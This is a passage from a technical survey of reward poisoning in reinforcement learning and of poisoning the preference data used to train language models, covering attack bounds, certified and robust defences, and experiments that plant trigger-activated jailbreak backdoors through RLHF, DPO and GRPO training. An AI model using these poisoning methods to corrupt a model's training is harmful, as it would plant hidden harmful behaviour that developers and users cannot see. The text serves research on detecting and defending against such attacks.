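| Task | Vulnerable: changes tapered off | Vulnerable: target behaviour learned | Robust: changes didn't taper off | Robust: target behaviour not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicts well how an attack fares against a particular representation. It can't establish whether MountainCar itself is robust, because MountainCar tested as robust with some representations and not with others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not carry over to the original task, although their conclusion describes intrinsic robustness as a strong safeguard for applied systems. An operator would have to run the test on the features the deployed agent uses, for each target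 policy that seems worrying.

### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

If the environment offers no protection, the learner needs a defence. Banihashem and colleagues assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, in Euclidean length, that puts the target policy ahead by a margin ε. The agent sees only the poisoned rewards, but it can work out which true rewards such an attacker would have turned into them. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case score over those possible true rewards.

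In the earlier example with random transitions, the attack that changes the rewards least leaves rewards of 0.7 for the target action and 0.5 for the other in state 1, and 0.6 and 0.4 in state 2. Each neighbour of the target policy then scores below it by exactly the attack's margin, 0.1. This is suspicious, because an attacker who minimises the change never lowers a rival policy's score further than necessary. In each state, the true reward for the target action may have been lower by some unknown amount, and the true reward for the other action higher by the same amount.

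If the agent picks each action half the time, the unknown amounts cancel out. Its true average reward is then 0.55 per step, compared with 0.35 for the target policy and 0.75 for the best policy. A policy that favoured the target action in either state could do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. In larger environments, the agent finds its policy by solving a linear program, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that its true score is always at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. On a four-state chain, the best policy scored 0.34, the defence 0.03 and the target policy −0.42. (The paper's caption appears to swap the target policy's true and poisoned scores.)

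The guarantee applies to the score, not to the improvement over having no defence. In some environments, the defence can do worse than the attacker's target policy.

The defence also depends heavily on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible. In the example, suppose the attacker lowers the reward for the other action in state 1 by an extra 0.1, to 0.4. The neighbour policy that takes this action now trails by 0.15 instead of 0.1, so the agent no longer treats the rewards in state 1 as suspicious. It takes the target action there and earns 0.35, the same as it would with no defence.

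The agent also has to guess an upper limit on the margin. If the guess is too low, the agent adopts the target policy. If it is too high and nobody has attacked, the agent may mistake a genuine narrow lead for poisoning and give up reward unnecessarily. An attacker who knows the limit can choose a larger margin, though this requires larger changes to the rewards. Random noise also weakens the defence, because it breaks the exact ties that reveal the attack. In simulations with noise, the defence still did better than no defence, but noise added after the attack hurt it more than noise added before.

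In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the agent learn which guess to use. The attacker and defender play T rounds, each with new true rewards. In every round, the attacker picks a setting for its attack, such as the margin, and the defender picks a setting for its defence. The attacker has an unlimited budget, and after each round it sees the defender's choice and the defender's strategy for choosing. The defender sees the poisoned rewards and, once it has committed to a policy, that policy's true score.

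The defender treats its possible settings as the arms of a bandit and chooses among them with Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits whose rewards an adversary may choose. The defender's total shortfall against the best single setting in hindsight grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. No defender can improve on that rate when the true rewards are themselves adversarial. If the true rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm does better, especially when the attacker changes its strategy slowly.

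The comparison with the best setting is only useful if some setting works. If the attacker uses a different type of attack from the one assumed, every setting may be poor, and the defender will only learn to use the least bad one. The defender also needs a score that the attacker hasn't altered after every round, which many victims of reward poisoning won't have. But the result depends on having a model of the attack. Nika and colleagues prove that defences that ignore the attack's structure and the poisoned rewards can have a shortfall that grows in proportion to T.

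### Limiting the damage from any attack

Corruption-robust algorithms assume nothing about the attacker's goal, but their guarantees weaken as the total corruption C increases. One such algorithm is BARBAR-RL, which Yifang Chen, Simon Du and Kevin Jamieson published in 2021. Its regret is at most √T + C², ignoring constants and logarithms, if the attacker can see the agent's actions before corrupting the rewards.

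Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000. A total corruption of 30 adds 900 to the bound, which is barely noticeable. A total corruption of 1,000 adds a million, or one per episode, and the bound no longer rules out an agent that does badly in every episode. The guarantee therefore stops being useful when the total corruption C reaches about √T, which is also roughly the amount that Rangi and colleagues' combined attack needs. They use this limit to show that no attack can reliably force a target policy on every learner of this quality with substantially less corruption. A corruption-robust agent can be safe from a small disturbance, but the total corruption used in attacks on no-regret learners keeps growing and can exceed what the agent tolerates.

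For agents that learn from stored data, a certified defence gives a number instead of a growth rate. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a technique from differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a trained model. They train 50 copies of the agent and add random noise to the updates, so that changing a few records can't shift the range of likely policies very far. This gives a lower bound on the average score after poisoning:

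poisoned score ≥ e^(−λ) × (clean score − b·q)

Here b is the highest possible score, q is a small allowance for cases where the privacy guarantee fails, and λ grows with the number of records the attacker may alter. When q is negligible, the bound is half the clean score at λ ≈ 0.69. A second guarantee covers individual decisions and gives the number of records an attacker could alter without changing the action most copies choose.

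The noise lowers performance somewhat even if nobody attacks. Liu and colleagues measured the scores below for DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm, in clean versions of two Atari games. The last column gives the average number of corrupted trajectories (recorded episodes) that a decision provably withstands. COPA is an earlier certified defence.

| Game | Training | Measured clean score | Certified number of corrupted trajectories |
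|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | None |
| Freeway | Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | None |
| Breakout | Low noise | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | High noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

On Freeway, the certified average score stays above half the clean score even if an attacker corrupts up to 7.17% of the trajectories, or about 70 of the 976 in the dataset. On Breakout, the limit is 2.05%. Liu and colleagues put COPA's figure for Freeway at 0.008%, but that would be less than one of the 976 trajectories, so the two Freeway figures can't be compared directly. COPA also certifies particular runs of the game rather than average scores.

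The certificate holds whether the attacker changes rewards, states or actions, and whatever the attacker's goal, so it relies on few assumptions about the attack. The main one is a limit on the number of corrupted records, and there is no guarantee once the attacker exceeds it. The calculation also starts from the score of an agent trained on clean data, which an owner can't measure if the dataset is already poisoned. The certificate also can't identify which records are corrupted.

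None of these guarantees covers a deep learner attacked while it learns online. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, try adversarial training instead. Their learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which works out how to act from the history of actions and rewards in its input. During training, an attacker learns to lower the transformer's true score by poisoning the rewards, while the transformer learns to choose good actions despite the poisoning. The method needs no formula for the attack, but adversarial training in general gives no bound on the damage from an attacker unlike those the learner trained against.

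## Poisoning the preference data that trains language models

Developers of language models derive a reward from human judgements because nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. They show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. An attacker can corrupt the reward by tampering with these preference labels. In the terms used so far, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and an episode usually lasts one step.

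### From labels to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, assumes that each response y has a hidden reward r(y). A person prefers y to another response y′ with probability

σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this formula in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that assigns a number to each response, to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. They then train the language model against it, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), to maximise

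average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is the language model as it was before this stage, and β controls how far training can move away from it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. The policy π that maximises the expression above satisfies

r(y) = β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + constant

where the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so developers can substitute π for r in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model to the labels directly.

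The attacks on ordinary rewards could lower a reward by a precise amount, such as 0.2. An attacker who poisons preference data can only flip a label or add a pair, and each label affects the policy indirectly, through a fit to all the labels at once. A pair also loses influence as the model learns to give the preferred response a higher reward than the other. Once the gap is large, the pair hardly changes the parameters.

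### Adding pairs

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many preference pairs an attacker must add to make the learner adopt a target policy π†. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner picks the policy that maximizes it, with no penalty for departing from the reference model. The attacker first finds weights ω† under which π† beats each neighbour policy by a margin, as in the attacks on ordinary rewards, and then adds pairs that make the learner fit those weights.

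Suppose the dataset is empty at first. The learner keeps its weights small by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖ω‖² to its loss. If the attacker adds n identical pairs, their push balances the pull of the penalty when

n · x/(1 + eˣ) = λ‖ω†‖²

where x is the preferred response's lead in reward. The fraction x/(1 + eˣ) is never above 0.278, so the attacker needs at least λ‖ω†‖²/0.278 pairs. With λ = 1 and weights of length 5, that is 90 pairs.

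Clean pairs may pull the weights away from the attacker's target. Nika and colleagues prove an upper bound on how many pairs the attacker needs to add to overcome this in RLHF, with or without the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The bound grows in proportion to the number of clean pairs. They prove a similar upper bound for DPO. These bounds don't rule out smaller attacks, and if the clean data already favour the target, the attacker may not need to add any pairs.

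Their only lower bound that allows for clean data is for DPO:

added pairs ≥ N₀ − clean pairs

Here N₀ grows with the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the reference model. If N₀ is 1,000, an attacker must add at least 600 pairs to a dataset of 400 clean ones. With 1,000 clean pairs, the bound is zero. The bound falls as the clean dataset grows because it sets a minimum on the total number of pairs, clean and poisoned, and some clean pairs may happen to help the attacker.

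Nika and colleagues prove that adding a number of preference pairs that grows linearly with the original dataset can be enough for an attack, but they don't prove that an attacker needs that many. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) nevertheless states that the attacker needs to add a number of pairs "scaling linearly with the original dataset".

### Flipping labels

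Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can flip existing labels but can't add pairs. They assume log-linear DPO, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for each prompt.

Let v be the preferred response's features minus the other's, and let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The pair contributes −β·σ(−z)·v to the gradient, the vector the learner uses to update its weights. If the attacker flips the label, the pair contributes β·σ(z)·v instead. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by βv, whatever the current weights are. The attacker can therefore calculate every flip's effect on the gradient before training starts.

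Training settles where the gradient is zero. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy's weights. To make training settle there, the attacker needs flips whose shifts add up to −g†. The features have length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

‖g†‖/(2β)

flips. With β = 0.1 and ‖g†‖ = 20, that is 100. Lowering β makes each flip weaker, but it also shrinks the part of g† that comes from the data, so it doesn't protect the model in proportion.

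This bound can grow with the dataset. The gradient g† sums contributions from every clean pair, so if the clean labels consistently conflict with the target, a larger number of clean pairs increases its norm and the attacker needs more flips. The analysis of added pairs has no comparable result.

A hundred flips would be enough only if every shift had the maximum length and pointed in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues give a stricter test based on the similarity between shifts. If the cosine similarity between every two shifts is between -0.1 and 0.1, the attacker in this example needs at least 312 flips. The attacker cannot reach some targets no matter how many labels they flip, and deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard.

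Yang and colleagues therefore use two approximate methods, one based on lattices and a much faster one that picks flips greedily. They tested both on 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and their target was the policy produced by flipping seven labels they had chosen. Both methods found those seven labels and no others. The resulting policy was about 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean labels, measured by the sum of differences in probability. But this choice of target guaranteed that a solution existed, and the seven flips were 14% of the labels. The test shows that the methods can find a hidden attack in a simple model, which is easier than forcing an arbitrary policy on a large language model.

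### Experiments on language models

The first experiments showed that attackers could change a language model's behavior by poisoning its preference data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor that made a model produce prohibited content when a trigger appeared. In the same year, Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues flipped preference labels to make models give longer answers. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO-based methods.

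*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole training sequence. Developers usually train a model to imitate example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they begin preference training. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned one or both stages for four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, then counted how often each model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

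In the table, the percentages for supervised data are shares of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, out of 24,500 examples in total, so poisoning 2% means poisoning 90 examples. The percentages for preference data are shares of all the preference pairs. The DPO results are for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Preference training | Supervised data poisoned | Preference data poisoned | Harmful compliance with trigger |
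|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| DPO | None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| DPO | None | 2% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| DPO | 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| Reward model and PPO | None | 5% | Near zero |
| Reward model and PPO | 2% | 5% | High on larger models, near zero on the smallest |

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples made models comply with over 90% of triggered requests before any preference training. DPO or PPO on clean data brought this rate close to zero, but the backdoor could return if the attacker had also poisoned the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing each training stage separately underestimates the danger. They also compare attacks with the same "total budget" of 1.5%, but this figure adds percentages of two different datasets, so it isn't a common measure of the attacker's effort.

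Poisoning only the reward model probably fails because PPO trains on responses the language model generates. If the model always refuses, it never produces the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model would score highly. Poisoning the supervised data as well can make the model produce some of these answers. DPO doesn't have this obstacle because it trains on the responses already in the dataset.

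The strongest results depend on a coordinated attack that uses the same trigger in both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two independent attackers with different triggers, the later attack dominated under DPO. Under PPO, the supervised trigger had no measurable effect and the preference trigger had almost none. Two uncoordinated attackers therefore pose much less of a threat than one who can poison both datasets.

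### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

These experiments suggest that DPO is easier to poison, at least with a backdoor. But the poisoned data doesn't always have much effect on what the model writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports on models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Training raised the share of poisoned training pairs in which the model favoured the attacker's response from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. Yet the attack succeeded on only 30% of new prompts for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. One possible reason is that DPO teaches a model to rank one response above another, which doesn't necessarily make it likely to write the higher-ranked one.

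Nika and colleagues' theory suggests that DPO can be harder to poison than RLHF when the attacker's target is far from the reference model. They divide a lower bound on the number of preference pairs an attacker must add to poison DPO by an upper bound on the number needed for RLHF. If the ratio is above 1, DPO is harder to poison.

The result depends heavily on the amount of clean data. The examples above use N₀ = 1,000, λ = 1 and target reward weights of length 5. With these values and no clean data, an attacker needs at least 1,000 added pairs against DPO, while 90 are guaranteed to work against RLHF, so poisoning DPO takes at least 11 times as many. With 100 clean pairs, the attacker needs at least 900 pairs against DPO, while the number guaranteed to work against RLHF rises to about 3,700. The ratio is then 0.24, and the bounds no longer show that either method is harder to poison. Nika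 and colleagues argue that targets are usually far enough from the reference model for the comparison to be useful, but that would require N₀ to be larger than the clean dataset, and preference datasets can contain more than 100,000 pairs.

The experiments and the theory also concern different attacks. In the theory, the attacker knows the environment, can write preference pairs with any features, and wants to control the policy on all prompts. The learner is a simple model that finds the exact optimum. In the experiments, the attacker only wants to plant a backdoor, so the poisoned model may stay close to the reference model on most prompts. The theory shows no clear advantage for DPO in that case. It also leaves out PPO's difficulty in finding responses that earn reward. DPO may well be easier to backdoor but harder to move to a completely different policy.

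### Rewards computed by rule

Developers can avoid preference labels altogether when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. They often train such models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to a prompt, a rule scores each one, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each response:

(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

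If 3 out of 12 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes every word in a response more or less likely according to that response's advantage.

GRPO needs no preference labels when its rewards are computed by rule, but it can also use a reward model learned from preferences, which can be poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues consider only the first case when they call GRPO essentially robust to preference poisoning. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned the preference data used in training image generators, including some trained with a form of GRPO, and reached success rates of up to 96.88%.

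An attacker can supply poisoned responses even when the reward rule is intact. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied decentralised training, in which participants share their responses and each trains a model on all of them. The attacker submitted correct answers with unwanted material in the working. The rule checked only the format and the final answer, so these responses earned full reward, and training reinforced the unwanted material along with the solution.

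When a quarter of the participants were malicious, the honest participants' models learned to insert an arbitrary phrase in almost 100% of responses within 40 rounds of training. In other tests, about 90% of the relevant responses contained a false sum the attacker had chosen, and over half of the coding answers imported the attacker's software library. These tests used models with 1.5 billion parameters.

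The attacker corrupts the experience from which the model learns. This isn't reward poisoning as defined here, because the rule gives each response the same score it would have given an honest participant's. It is closer to reward hacking, except that an attacker supplies the behaviour that the rule fails to penalise. The distinction is less clear when the attacker supplies a whole group of responses, because adding wrong answers raises the advantage of the poisoned correct ones, which changes the learning signal without changing any reward.

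Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One rejected responses containing words that the shared model was unlikely to have written. It stopped the inserted phrase and the imported library, but not the false sum. The other used a separate language model as a judge and gave no reward to responses that the judge flagged as malicious. It also stopped the phrase and the library, and honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but the judge accepted only about 75% of good, honest solutions. Neither defence stopped an attack that made responses needlessly long.

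A developer who trains a model centrally avoids untrusted participants but may still use untrusted prompts. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor by poisoning only the prompts, with almost no effect on the model's performance in training. Checkable rewards therefore protect against false preference labels but not against other kinds of poisoning.

### Defending preference data

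Robust training objectives are meant to limit the influence of bad labels, but most were designed for random mistakes, whereas an attacker chooses the most damaging ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence against chosen flips that uses the fixed gradient shift βv. A flip reverses v but doesn't change its length, so the defender can rank pairs by their potential influence without knowing which labels are false. The defence then removes the K most influential pairs or gives them less weight. If K is at least the number of flips and the model is log-linear, there is a guaranteed limit on how far the learned policy can move from one trained on clean data.

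They tested the defence on 160,000 Stanford preference pairs with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, removing those pairs reduced divergence from the clean policy, from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case for the defence, because it discards the same pairs the attacker chose. The improvement was much smaller against the greedy targeted attack. DPO with an added penalty for diverging from the reference model had a divergence of 0.1296, and also removing influential pairs reduced it by 9.3%, to 0.1176. With fewer flips, the clean data lost by removing pairs could outweigh the benefit.

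Filtering aims to remove the bad pairs themselves. In *SAFER* (2026, first published in 2025), Shi, Xie and colleagues break a reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features and pick out 32 related to safety. They then use these to score each pair by how much safer the preferred response looks than the other. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised a 1-billion-parameter reward model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.30 to 94.20, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 94.86 to 96.46. Removing 4% at random gave 92.97 and 94.32. Removing more than 4% brought no further improvement.

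The data in these filtering tests contained ordinary errors rather than an attack. Shi and colleagues also used their scores to choose which labels to flip. Flipping the highest-scoring 5% cut the safety scores to 71.76 and 75.14, while the models' scores for ordinary chat stayed about the same. The filter might catch such flips, because reversing a pair also reverses its score. But a defender might have to build the filter from a reward model trained on the poisoned data, and Shi and colleagues didn't test that.

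Some attacks use only correct labels. In one version of Duan and colleagues' attack, the attacker submits pairs of images for honest annotators to label. The attacker has subtly altered the better image in each pair so that it looks normal to a person, but the reward model's image encoder represents it as containing content the attacker chose. When annotators correctly prefer that image, the reward model learns to favour the attacker's content. Duan and colleagues demonstrated this only for image generators, but it would get past any filter that relies on finding labels people disagree with.
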